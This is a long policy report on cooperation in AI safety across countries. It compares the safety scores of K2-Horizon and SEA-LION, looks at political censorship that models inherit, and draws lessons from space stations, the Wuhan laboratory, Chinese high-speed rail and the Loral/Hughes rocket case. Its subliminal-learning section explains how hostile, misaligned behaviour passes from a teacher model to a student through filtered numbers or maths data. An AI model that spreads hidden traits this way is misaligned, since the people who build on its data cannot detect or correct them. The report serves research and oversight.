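The six K2-Horizon models became public in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The largest had the same average safety score as K2-V2, 0.901, but it scored higher on answering harmless questions that look suspicious (0.800, up from 0.637) and lower on resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards (0.918, down from 0.967). On the cyberattack test where K2 Think had scored 0.47, the largest K2-Horizon model scored 0.76, though the two teams may have sampled and graded the questions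 differently.

The institute also wrote tests for its own country, including one in which users make harmful requests about Emirati government bodies, royal family members, charities and infrastructure. K2-Horizon refused 99.5% of these requests, compared with 96% each for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The report suggests that the two Chinese models lacked the local context to recognise some requests as harmful. MBZUAI couldn't rely on a foreign base model to supply that context, so it had to decide for itself what its model should refuse.

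### SEA-LION: one team, several suppliers

AI Singapore designs its SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages and has built them on both US and Chinese models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a generation based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma 2. Version 4 used Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival regional model. Version 4.8, released in September 2026, is based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

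The same team built SEA-LION v4 on both Gemma and Qwen, which helps in comparing the two bases, but it also trained the versions differently. It gave the Gemma version about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages and the Qwen version about 100 billion in seven. If one turned out safer, the cause could be Google's or Alibaba's original work, or the different training in Singapore.

Version 4.8 can at least be compared with the supplier's own models. The scores below come from a test of whether a model can tell safe text from unsafe text. The team ran each model eight times and scaled the results so that guessing scores about 0.

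| Language | NVIDIA, 30B | SEA-LION, 30B | NVIDIA, 120B | SEA-LION, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 32.8 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 54.4 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 27.3 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.7 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 40.5 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The smaller SEA-LION model did worse than NVIDIA's in three languages and better in two. The larger one improved in five, though only slightly in Vietnamese, and got worse in Filipino and Indonesian. The Indonesian result is the clearest warning, because a developer that looked only at the overall score would have missed the decline. Indonesian was among the languages the team weighted most heavily in training, and the larger model's overall Indonesian score rose from 70.8 to 73.1 while its safety score fell by almost six points.

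A model that learns a language doesn't automatically learn to recognise unsafe text in it. The smaller model's score for understanding Tamil rose from 19.4 to 75.3, but it still recognised unsafe Tamil text no better than chance.

These figures don't measure refusals. A model can identify a request as dangerous and still answer it, or refuse every request in a language it handles poorly. The figures also aren't a clean comparison of one model before and after training, because AI Singapore started from NVIDIA's pretrained versions and the table shows NVIDIA's finished models.

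NVIDIA's influence also went beyond the starting weights. During post-training, a much larger Nemotron model acted as a teacher. It scored the new model's answers token by token, and training moved the new model's choices closer to the teacher's. AI Singapore then merged the new model's weights with those of finished NVIDIA models. For the smaller SEA-LION model, it used a newer NVIDIA model that scored only 14.1 on safety in Thai. The merger may have contributed to the drop from 56.7 to 45.8, but the team doesn't report testing the model without it.

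### Political restrictions the builder may not want

Some refusals reflect the politics of the country where a model was made. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted both outright refusals and answers that left out or played down important facts. They found some such behaviour in all three groups of models, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience.

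Chinese developers have a legal duty to filter political content. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this duty to a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 content rules. A company in Nairobi or Berlin that builds on a Chinese model has no such duty and may regard the same filtering as censorship.

A company that downloads another country's model inherits the restrictions that the original developer trained into the weights, but not those enforced by a filter on the developer's servers. *R1dacted* (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1 model with more than 10,000 prompts that triggered political restrictions. The restrictions were strong in R1 and passed, imperfectly, to models distilled from it, meaning models trained on its outputs. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes in its summary of the study that the restrictions also persisted across languages, so a builder can't assume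 that they apply only in Chinese.

Counting refusals misses some censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's model rarely refused outright, but its final answers to politically sensitive questions often differed from its written reasoning, particularly when a question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people. Earlier researchers had found a much higher rate of censorship in versions of Qwen distilled from R1. Both the base model, Qwen, and the teacher, R1, were Chinese, so the result doesn't show how much of the censorship came from each.

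K2 Think could have inherited similar restrictions from Qwen, but the four areas in its published safety tests didn't cover political omissions. By the time of K2-Horizon, the institute was testing political behaviour, but only with leading questions about institutions in its own country, the UAE. It treated a balanced answer as the ideal. K2-Horizon declined 12% of the questions and answered 71% with complete neutrality. K2-V2 had declined 29.5%, which raised its neutrality score because the test counted a refusal as balanced.

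These scores depend on what the graders considered balanced, and the institute tested its model on questions about the state where it works. A foreign partner might want to examine the questions before adopting the test or the model's behaviour.

The same partner would also have to check the model's safety refusals after removing any political ones. Training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken refusals, so deliberately making a model more open about politics might also make it more willing to help with something dangerous.

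### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire behaviour from training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls and had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted number sequences and trained a second copy, the "student", on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

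In a more worrying experiment, the researchers trained a copy of the larger GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in general. They had this teacher produce numbers and deleted 34 that had strong associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students whose teachers behaved well. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems. Although the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of bad behaviour, about 8% of the student's answers were harmful or hostile, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

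The preference passed reliably from teacher to student only when the two models had the same starting weights or closely matched ones. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are different models but reportedly share their starting weights.

If a student model learns to match a teacher that started from the same weights, its first small training step moves it at least partly in the direction the teacher moved, except in a special case, whatever the training data are about. Suppose both models start with weights *w*, and training moves the teacher by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about *Jd*. If the student learns to match them by reducing the squared error, its first small step is in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this direction and *d* is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd*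 = |*Jd*|², which is positive unless *Jd* is zero. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

This argument covers one small training step, whereas real training takes many. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how robust the effect is in open-weight models. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of additions to them. The effect was strongest when those additions were of moderate size, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one case, a student model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when given the same instructions as in training, but only 12.9% of the time without them. Its normal rate was 8.9%.

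Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is fragile. They couldn't examine OpenAI's own training service, which Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments, so their results don't rule out a stronger effect there. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues called traits such as a favourite animal simplistic and said that the passing of more complex traits needs further research.

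Subliminal learning is a more plausible risk when two countries build on the same open model than when they use different ones. Suppose a company in one country trains its copy of Qwen badly, then sells maths exercises generated by that copy. A company elsewhere that buys the exercises to train its own copy might pick up some of the bad behaviour even if it checks every answer, especially if it uses LoRA to save money. K2-V2 had a different base from its OpenAI teacher, so it probably didn't pick up behaviour this way. It could still learn a refusal that appeared openly in the teacher's answers, just as the distilled Qwen models could learn political restrictions from R1.

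Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also examine where models and training data came from. In a joint project, each partner would need to tell the other which base model produced its data, not just hand over a cleaned dataset.

### Inherited behaviour and adopted practice

K2 Think refused harmful requests before its builders reported any training to make it do so. This doesn't show that MBZUAI had adopted a safety norm from Alibaba, because a builder can accidentally get a well-behaved model, then lose that behaviour in the next round of training, without having a policy on either.

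A builder's work after it changes its base model helps show which safety practices it has adopted, because it loses the behaviour stored in the old weights but can keep its own practices. When MBZUAI dropped Qwen, it began to write safety data and tested the next model on 72 datasets instead of 23. For K2-Horizon, it used 88 chat tasks, four Emirati tests and 311 tasks for agents. This looks like an adopted practice, though it doesn't seem to have come from Alibaba, because the tests were mostly public research datasets and an OpenAI model graded the chat answers.

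AI Singapore has also developed practices that none of its suppliers could have provided ready-made. The safety test for SEA-LION v4.8 comes from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers seven regional languages. Native speakers wrote or checked every example, and three of the paper's authors also worked on SEA-LION v4.8. The related *SEA-Guard* (2026) trains a separate safety filter on local material in eight languages, because translated English data often leave out sensitive subjects specific to the region.

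There is less evidence that either team would give something up for safety. MBZUAI released K2 Think with a score of 0.47 on the cyberattack test, and AI Singapore released two models that were worse than NVIDIA's at recognising unsafe Indonesian text. Both teams published the results, so outsiders can at least see the problem. The K2-Horizon report also says the smallest models' weaker judgement should limit where people deploy them, but the institute can't enforce that limit because it has published the weights.

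## How joint work lowers standards: divided responsibility, deadlines and missing oversight

A team that builds on a downloaded model makes every later safety decision itself, but partners in a joint project divide those decisions, so each can assume that another has dealt with a danger. They may also rush because their governments have promised results by a certain date. Sometimes a partner expects to oversee the finished project but loses the chance, or sells a technology to a buyer who pushes it further than its designers intended. Any of these can dilute safety practices without anyone deciding to lower a standard.

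Two space stations, a laboratory and a railway provide better records of this than any AI project so far.

### Shuttle-Mir: each side answers for its own spacecraft

Between 1995 and 1998, seven American astronauts lived for months at a time on Mir, Russia's ageing space station, and NASA's Space Shuttle docked with it nine times. The programme, called Shuttle-Mir, prepared the two countries to build the International Space Station (ISS) together.

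*Section 6*, Sotnikov and Johnson's account of the joint safety group they chaired, describes how Russia and the US divided responsibility for safety. Russia was responsible for everyone aboard Mir, including the Americans, and the US for everyone aboard the Shuttle. The US was also responsible for each approach until the two vehicles touched. A side that put equipment in the other's spacecraft had to certify it, and both sides had to certify anything hazardous.

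NASA sent people to Mir without first doing a rigorous safety analysis of the station. Its inspector general, Roberta Gross, explained why at a 1997 hearing of the House Committee on Science, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight, Part I*. The Russians lacked the kind of paperwork NASA was used to and were reluctant to share proprietary information. Reconstructing the paperwork would have been expensive, and the lessons from Mir would have come too late for the ISS. So NASA relied on Mir's record, which had been good.

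Charles Harlan, a former safety director at NASA's Johnson Space Center, objected in a June 1997 letter that NASA had accepted a different standard of human safety for Shuttle-Mir than for the Shuttle or the ISS (NASA Watch, 1997). The formal analysis covered only the new joint activities, so nobody had a documented baseline of risk for measuring Mir's decline. Harlan thought foreign policy was apparently the most compelling reason for the programme. If he was right, NASA, the stricter partner, had lowered its standard for the sake of the partnership.

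### The fire and the collision

By then Mir had had a serious fire, which Gross described in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's Letter to Congress Concerning the Shuttle-Mir Program* (1997). On 23 February 1997 a canister that produces oxygen from solid fuel burned out of control, with a flame one to four feet long. Mir had two escape craft with three seats each, but the fire blocked the way to one of them, leaving three seats for the six people on board. Mission control in Moscow did not tell Houston until afterwards.

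The Americans also knew little about how Mir worked. Norman Thagard, the first American to live there, had diagrams of its electrical system, but the Russians had asked him not to pass them on. Astronauts trained to ride in the escape craft, not to fly it.

On 25 June the crew tested a new way of docking an unmanned cargo ship by hand. A camera on the approaching ship sent a picture of Mir to a small screen inside the station. The crew had no instrument to show distance or closing speed, so they estimated both from how large Mir looked against a grid of squares. The ship hit the station and punctured its Spektr module. To seal the module off, the crew had to cut and disconnect cables, and Mir lost 35 per cent of its power.

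The two governments had already set up a joint commission under Thomas Stafford, a former astronaut, and Vladimir Utkin, a Russian rocket designer. The Stafford-Utkin Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999) lists a dozen or so contributing causes of the collision, whereas other investigators had tended to blame one person or organisation. The crew had last practised docking in a simulator five and a half months earlier, and the simulator didn't show the Earth and clouds moving behind the station. They were tired and out of radio contact, and they had fuel for only one attempt. The planners' safety review had left out some of the organisations that ran the station.

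Money was also a factor. James Oberg, an American space engineer who testified at the House hearing, traced the test to the loss of a Ukrainian supplier of reliable guidance equipment. According to Gross's letter, cosmonauts earned an extra $1,000 for a manual docking, which could have encouraged them to take risks.

Divided responsibility does not explain all of this, since Russia might have run the same test with no American aboard. But the partnership exposed an astronaut, Michael Foale, to a test that NASA had no agreed right to approve. In August, NASA's programme manager, Frank Culbertson, wrote to ask the Russians for a plan to include the US in reviewing and approving significant activities on Mir. Gross pointed out that NASA had been in the programme since 1995. Less than two weeks after Culbertson's letter, the Russians changed the cosmonaut assignment for a risky repair without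 consulting NASA.

### What each side judged safe

NASA could refuse to send the next astronaut, David Wolf, to Mir, and at a hearing on 18 September 1997 Congress asked whether it should. Culbertson said that every internal review had found the mission safe. Foale had written from orbit that Mir's life support was good enough for Wolf. Culbertson promised that if he ever found the mission unsafe, he would not send Wolf.

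Gross was less sure about the reviews. Some NASA employees had told her that speaking frankly about Mir would endanger their careers, and some said the wish to preserve the partnership kept NASA from applying proper criteria consistently. Others supported the process. Gross had spent less than two months on the inquiry and said she was raising concerns rather than reporting a systematic evaluation.

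The day after the hearing, Stafford and Utkin signed a joint statement that the risk was within the programme's original limits. NASA sent Wolf a week later, after two more independent reviews, according to a NASA briefing (1997). Wolf and the last American on Mir, Andrew Thomas, both came home safely. But if Harlan was right that nobody had measured Mir's risk at the start, the joint statement showed mainly that experts on both sides were willing to continue, and gave little idea of how likely another accident was.

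Mir's defenders also had a reasonable case. Members of Stafford's team who visited Russia that spring found the station's reliability questionable, but thought it had become more robust as the Russians added modules and backup equipment. They also thought the US was learning a great deal about living in space continuously. The Russians were less strict than NASA about documentation but had far more practice at keeping an old station habitable.

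### How the accidents changed the rules

The collision gave NASA a say in safety decisions, which it had lacked. The commission recommended that the crew never again try that kind of docking in normal operations without instruments to measure distance and speed. In an emergency, they could try it only if American and Russian experts both agreed it was safe. Experts from both countries would also evaluate any new experimental technique that affected flight safety before the crew tested it. For the ISS, the partners were to agree on all docking operations and take part in planning them from the first stage.

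The fire led to extra inspections of the canisters, extinguishers closer to them, more gas masks and a clear path to the escape craft. The commission thought a missing gasket and some organic contamination had probably caused the fire. It called the fire a random event because crews had used more than 2,000 such canisters on Russian stations. When the commission published its final report in August 1999, investigators still had not finished or released their full analysis.

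The joint safety group had been finding less dramatic problems since before the first docking. A leak in the passage between the spacecraft could have disabled the hooks that released the Shuttle. It could also have blocked the backup plan, a spacewalk in which astronauts would undo 96 bolts. NASA added a hatch in response. The Shuttle's firefighting gas could have spread into Mir, so the partners agreed to close the hatches before fighting a fire. The drinking water was also a possible problem, because the Americans treated theirs with iodine and the Russians used silver.

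A fault deep inside one vehicle, such as a Shuttle thruster that wouldn't shut off, could overload the structure of the other. Sotnikov and Johnson concluded that neither side could find such risks alone, and that it was "totally inadequate" to set requirements in advance and then check only the interfaces, where the two systems connect.

Most of the equipment changes were on the American side. For example, a Russian connector carried both the main and backup circuits of the docking system, which broke a NASA rule. NASA separated the circuits in its half of the wiring, and the Russian half stayed as it was. The partners had discussed the problem and reduced the danger, but the Russians did not adopt the American rule in this case.

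### The leak on the International Space Station

The procedures worked out on Mir did not settle who decides when the partners disagree. Since September 2019, air has been leaking from a tunnel in the ISS's Russian Zvezda module that leads to a docking port. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) called the cracks and leaks a top safety risk and reported that the leak rate had reached its highest level yet in April 2024.

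The successor to Stafford and Utkin's commission met in Moscow in September 2024, mainly to discuss the leak, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS*. Bob Cabana, who led the American side, said afterwards that the two agencies had no common understanding of the likely causes or how serious the consequences could be.

| | NASA | Roscosmos, the Russian space agency |
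|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | Several together, including pressure, mechanical stress and material properties | Mostly metal fatigue from tiny vibrations |
| Danger | Part of the module could fail catastrophically | The crew can close the hatch before the leak becomes untenable |

*The ISS has been leaking for 5 years* describes the views on the cause, and SpaceNews reported NASA's fear of a catastrophic failure. SpaceNews also reported that the partners had not agreed on what leak rate is untenable, and so on when to close the hatch permanently, which makes Roscosmos's confidence in the hatch less reassuring. The station would lose a docking port if the hatch were closed permanently.

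In August 2025 the agencies signed a protocol to lower the pressure in the tunnel when nobody was using it. Cabana later said crews did not always keep to the lower pressure, according to ISS Tracker's *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks*. NASA had a written safety rule but no way to enforce it in a Russian module.

In the first week of June 2026 the leak on the International Space Station grew to two pounds of air a day. Roscosmos decided to cut away a bracket to reach a suspected crack, but NASA thought the cutting could put the surrounding structure at greater risk. NASA's account mentions no power to forbid the work. NASA instead ordered five crew members into their SpaceX capsule, ready to leave. Roscosmos then paused the repair to take more measurements, and the five went back to work. Roscosmos had said the leak endangered neither the crew nor the station,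 according to Russia Herald's *NASA crew takes cover while Russian cosmonauts fix ISS leak*. The News International's *International Space Station leak crisis* (2026) reported that the agencies still disagreed about the tunnel's future two weeks later.

Communication seems to have improved since the Mir fire, because this time NASA knew about the dangerous step beforehand and could protect its crew. But after three decades of joint work, each agency still makes the final decision about its own modules, even though a structural failure in one could endanger everyone aboard.

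### The French role in the Wuhan laboratory

France and China agreed in 2004, the year after the SARS epidemic, to build a laboratory in Wuhan for studying the most dangerous viruses. It would be the first in mainland China at biosafety level 4, the highest level, where researchers work in sealed suits with their own air supply. France provided design expertise based on a laboratory in Lyon, supplied specialised equipment and trained Chinese staff. French security officials had opposed the project because they feared China might use the technology for military purposes.

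French leaders expected to stay involved. Alain Mérieux, a Lyon industrialist whose family had founded the French laboratory, co-chaired the steering committee. At the Wuhan laboratory's opening in February 2017, Prime Minister Bernard Cazeneuve said that about 50 French researchers would work there over five years. Their presence would have let France regularly see how the laboratory ran, although researchers are not inspectors and may not have the authority to stop unsafe work.

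Radio France's investigative unit reported in April 2020 that the 50 researchers never came. Chinese firms had taken over much of the construction, and the French engineering company Technip had refused to certify the building. Mérieux had left the committee in 2015, saying the laboratory now belonged to the Chinese. A joint committee on infectious diseases had stopped meeting in 2016.

Finland could withhold an operating permit from the plant its Soviet partner had designed at Loviisa. The Wuhan laboratory was in China and under Chinese regulators, so France had little left to withhold once it had delivered its equipment and knowledge. The French and Chinese governments had both described French participation as cooperation, but neither had required it for the laboratory to operate.

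It is harder to show that the laboratory became less safe as a result. American diplomats who visited in late 2017 and early 2018 cabled Washington that it had a serious shortage of trained technicians and investigators. Their visits were short, but Yuan Zhiming, who directed the laboratory, raised a related concern in 2019, when he wrote that many of China's high-security laboratories lacked specialised biosafety managers and money for routine operation. He was describing the whole country, and has defended the management of his own laboratory as strict. More French colleagues might have helped with training, but nobody can say how much.

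None of this shows where COVID-19 came from. The absence of a promised partner is not evidence of a leak, and leaks can happen even in well-supervised laboratories.

### High-speed trains and the Wenzhou crash

China's Ministry of Railways began buying high-speed trains from foreign companies in 2004, on condition that they transfer technology to Chinese factories. The suppliers included Kawasaki of Japan, Siemens of Germany and Bombardier of Canada. By 2010 trains based on the Kawasaki and Siemens designs were running at up to 350 km/h. Kawasaki's design was based on a train that ran at no more than 275 km/h in Japan.

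In public, the manufacturers complained mostly about who owned the technology. The bluntest objection to the speeds came from Yoshiyuki Kasai, chairman of the railway operator Central Japan Railway. He told the Financial Times in 2010 that China was running trains so close to their limits that safety suffered, and that his company would never do so. Kasai hoped to sell Japanese trains abroad in competition with China, but Zhou Yimin, a former senior engineer at the Chinese ministry, made a similar charge in the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald in June 2011. Zhou said the ministry had reached 350 km/h by using up the safety margin in foreign designs meant for 300 km/h.

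A train's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 350 km/h it carries 36 per cent more than at 300, and the brakes have to absorb all of it. Whether the higher speed is dangerous depends on what engineers have changed. China's railway ministry said its engineers had substantially redesigned the trains, with more power, new bodies and improved wheel assemblies, and had tested them thoroughly. A new minister still cut the top speed to 300 km/h from July 2011, partly to leave a larger margin. China returned to 350 km/h in 2017 with a newer train of its own design.

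On 23 July 2011, one high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The official investigation, which the State Council published that December, did not support Kasai's argument and attributed the crash to other causes. The crash had looked like proof that he was right because both trains derived from foreign designs.

The signalling equipment had a serious design flaw. When lightning blew a fuse in the control equipment at a nearby station, the system kept using the last data it had received, from when the track was empty, and kept the signals green. A safe design would have treated the missing data as a sign of danger and turned the signals red. A Chinese institute had designed the equipment, so the flaw did not come with the foreign trains.

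The ministry made the danger worse by letting the equipment into service without a proper technical review while it was rapidly opening new lines. On the night of the crash, railway staff handled the fault badly. The first train had stopped and was moving slowly again when the second hit it at about 99 km/h, far below the speeds that Kasai and Zhou had criticised. The investigators held 54 officials responsible, including the former minister.

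The speed dispute is therefore evidence that a buyer ran transferred technology with smaller margins. The crash shows how a deadline can weaken checks on how parts work together, but not that those margins were too small. The Wall Street Journal reported a related problem that October. Hitachi had sold signalling components to a Chinese supplier while keeping their designs secret, and a Hitachi executive wondered how the supplier could fit them safely into a larger system. The official investigators did not blame those components for the crash, but a seller that hides a design to protect its business also makes the design harder for the buyer to check.

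### Checking a model made in three countries

Partners can lose safety by dividing the checking. Suppose a project has 1,000 hazards and a competent checker finds 90% of those it looks for. If three checkers each examine everything and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given hazard is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so together they catch about 999. If they divide the hazards among themselves, they catch about 900.

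Suppose each of three partners checks only its own third of the project, and 20% of the hazards arise where the parts meet. If the partners find 90% of the hazards within the parts and none of the others, they find 72% of the total.

| Who checks | Hazards caught | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, everything | 900 | 100 |
| Three checkers, everything | 999 | 1 |
| Three checkers, each its own part | 720 | 280 |
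| Three checkers, each its own part, plus a fourth who checks everything | 972 | 28 |

Three checkers who divide the work catch fewer hazards than one who checks everything. Better specialists would still do worse, because even perfect ones would miss the 200 hazards between the parts. These figures are illustrative, and real checkers often share blind spots, so three who each check everything would rarely reach 99.9%.

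An AI model could have the same problem. Suppose the first country prepares the training data. It removes instructions for making dangerous viruses but keeps ordinary virology papers, since it expects the finished model to refuse harmful requests. The second country trains the model to refuse and tests it as a chatbot. The third checks that the service is reliable and obeys local law, then releases the model as an agent that can search the web and carry out long tasks. A user can now split a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps. The agent finds the missing instructions online and fills in the gaps with what it learned from the virology papers. Each country did its part competently, but none tested how the training data, the refusal training and the web access would work together.

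The remedy is to make one party accountable for the whole model. That party would test the model as users will receive it, with the same tools and access rules, and would have the power to stop the release. Like any partner with a veto, it would need access to the others' records and engineers. If it knew as little about its partners' work as NASA knew about Mir, it would have to certify the model's safety without being able to verify it.

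The party accountable for a jointly built model shouldn't be the one with the most to gain from releasing it on time. In 2011, China's Ministry of Railways was accountable for the whole railway. It planned the lines, ran the trains and regulated their safety, so the officials who could have delayed an opening to check the signals worked for the ministry that had promised the opening date.

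## When safety help also transfers capability

Checking a partner's work reveals how it functions, and explaining how to fix it may teach the partner to build something better. Much safety knowledge is therefore dual-use, with both civil and military applications. It can make a rival's technology more powerful as well as safer, or show the rival how to attack the helper's own systems. In the early 2000s, American satellite makers agreed to penalties of $52 million after helping China find out why its rockets kept failing.

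### Loral, Hughes and the Long March rockets

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over as it left the launch pad at Xichang and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. The explosion destroyed a nearby village and the American communications satellite on board. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other accounts put the number at about 100.

Loral, a Californian company, had built the satellite, and China Great Wall, a Chinese state-owned company, had sold the launch. Insurers had paid out almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures and refused to cover the next launch until outsiders had reviewed the Chinese investigation. China Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a Loral vice-president, to chair the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes, along with European and retired experts. Loral's president later said he had agreed to Loral's involvement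 because of serious safety problems at the launch site.

The Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the device that tracks a rocket's orientation. Lim's committee objected that this didn't explain the rocket's flight data. It suggested two other possible locations for the fault, including the unit's follow-up frame, and recommended testing all three explanations. China Great Wall had rejected the follow-up frame as a cause when the committee met in Beijing. The company started testing that explanation around 20 May, ten days after the committee faxed its report, and had abandoned its original theory by September. The fault was a deteriorating connection in the follow-up frame's power amplifier.

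The report also contained advice that any safety engineer might give. It recommended stricter quality control, tougher tests before flight and backups for critical parts, and it warned about risks to people near the launch site.

Loral had no export licence for any of this. At a company security meeting in April, an outside member had recommended that the State Department see any report before China did, but nobody passed the advice on to Lim's committee. An export analyst at the Defense Department found out about the report from a trade newspaper.

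Hughes had worked even more closely with Chinese engineers the year before. Kan (2003), in *China*, a chronology written for the US Congress, describes a joint investigation of another exploded rocket from February to August 1995. According to the Defense Department, Hughes pointed out serious flaws in how the Chinese modelled air pressure on the rocket's nose cone and showed them how to improve their calculation of the forces between rocket and satellite during flight. The Commerce Department had approved Hughes's report, but through a single licensing officer and without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

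### How much it helped Chinese missiles

China based its Long March 3 rockets on an intercontinental missile, the CSS-4. The CIA compared 11 types of technology used in launch rockets and ballistic missiles. Six were the same in both, including engines and propellants. Four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

Greater reliability makes a launch rocket safer and a missile more effective as a weapon. If a country has 20 missiles and each has an 80% chance of working, it can expect 16 to work. If better quality control raises the chance to 90%, it can expect 18 to work without building more.

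American officials disagreed about how much Lim's committee had given away.

| Who assessed it | Year | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1996 | No significant missile know-how passed to China |
| Defense Department | 1996 | The committee very likely led China to the real fault, with potential for moderate harm to US security |
| State Department | 1997 | The advice could make the guidance system significantly more reliable |
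| Defense Department's export control office | 1997 | The advice was likely to make rockets and ballistic missiles more reliable |
| Team from several agencies | 1998 | China may have found the fault sooner, and had seen Western diagnostic methods |

The 1998 team worried most about the diagnostic methods. Engineers who learn a better way to trace a failure can use it on any missile, whereas a repair to one amplifier helps only rockets that use that amplifier. This kind of tacit knowledge also makes joint safety work valuable.

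The Cox Report, the congressional inquiry that also accused China of stealing warhead designs, concluded that the committee had helped China find the fault and make its rockets more reliable. It also judged that China could adapt the Long March 3B's guidance system for a new mobile missile, the DF-31, if engineers made the system more rugged. The 1998 team thought China was unlikely to choose that system for a future intercontinental missile. The inquiry's five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*, so its conclusions weren't simply a partisan attack on President Clinton.

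Some specialists thought the report exaggerated. In *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University assessment of it, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) called its language inflammatory and said it overstated how much American missile technology had sped up the deployment of one Chinese missile. John Pike, a space policy analyst whose views Kan summarises, pointed out that Long March rockets are longer than the CSS-4, bend more in flight and have larger nose cones. This suggests that some of what Hughes taught concerned problems that are less severe in missiles.

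In a rebuttal reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1999), China denied that it had needed the help and said its scientists had independently traced the cause to the welding of a device in the follow-up frame. The order of events casts doubt on this claim, because the Chinese investigators had first blamed a different part and rejected the follow-up frame when the Americans raised it as a possible cause.

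China's rockets became more reliable. After failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 28 successful launches in a row. If each launch still had a 10% chance of failing, the probability of such a run would have been 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. So the improvement was probably real, but these figures don't establish how much of it came from Loral and Hughes and how much from China's own engineers.

Lewis Franklin, who wrote the Stanford assessment's missile chapter, thought the improvement was "not a bad outcome" because the rockets mostly launched American-built satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was* quotes his count of eight American satellites and one French one that China launched successfully between 1990 and 1998. The improvement also benefited the people living near the launch site.

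### The penalties

In January 2002 Loral settled all the related civil charges with the State Department for $20 million, without admitting or denying them, according to the consent agreement published by Justia. It agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend at least $6 million on complying with export rules. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million settlement of 123 charges, SpaceNews reported. They acknowledged that helping a launch operator could aid missile development. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without prosecuting either.

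A third company, Lockheed Martin, agreed to $13 million in penalties in 2000 for assessing a Chinese motor that moves satellites into their final orbit. Lockheed said it had sent its 50-page study to the Defense Department to have sensitive material removed. The department blacked out all but five pages. But the State Department said that Lockheed had already sent out unedited copies, and that giving China even the edited version broke the rules.

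Congress responded in March 1999 by moving satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the stricter State Department. Kan reports that China launched no commercial satellites between 2000 and October 2003, partly because of separate American sanctions over Chinese missile sales. The dispute therefore contributed to both the penalties and the end of the joint work.

### A statistical test from nuclear aid

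Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, looked for a general link between civil nuclear assistance and the pursuit of weapons. They studied technical assistance that the International Atomic Energy Agency has given its member states since 1972, for peaceful uses ranging from cancer treatment to power generation. They found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that prepare nuclear fuel and deal with it after use.

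The assistance might have made a weapons programme easier, or countries that already wanted weapons might have asked for more help. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries secretly want a bomb and start a weapons programme. Eight of those 10 ask for help with the fuel cycle and receive it, as do 18 of the other 90. Then 31% of the countries that receive help have a weapons programme, compared with 3% of those that don't, even if the help makes no difference. Researchers can adjust for known motives, such as a dangerous neighbour, but they can't easily measure a government's secret intentions. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can have a large effect on the results.

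The finding is about nuclear assistance rather than safety assistance, but it suggests that the subject of the help affects how much capability it transfers. Teaching a country to handle nuclear fuel gives it a skill that a weapons programme needs, while teaching it to guard a storeroom mostly doesn't. The same is probably true of AI.

### Four risks in four kinds of AI safety work

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways that working with a rival on AI safety could go wrong. The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give someone a chance to commit sabotage.

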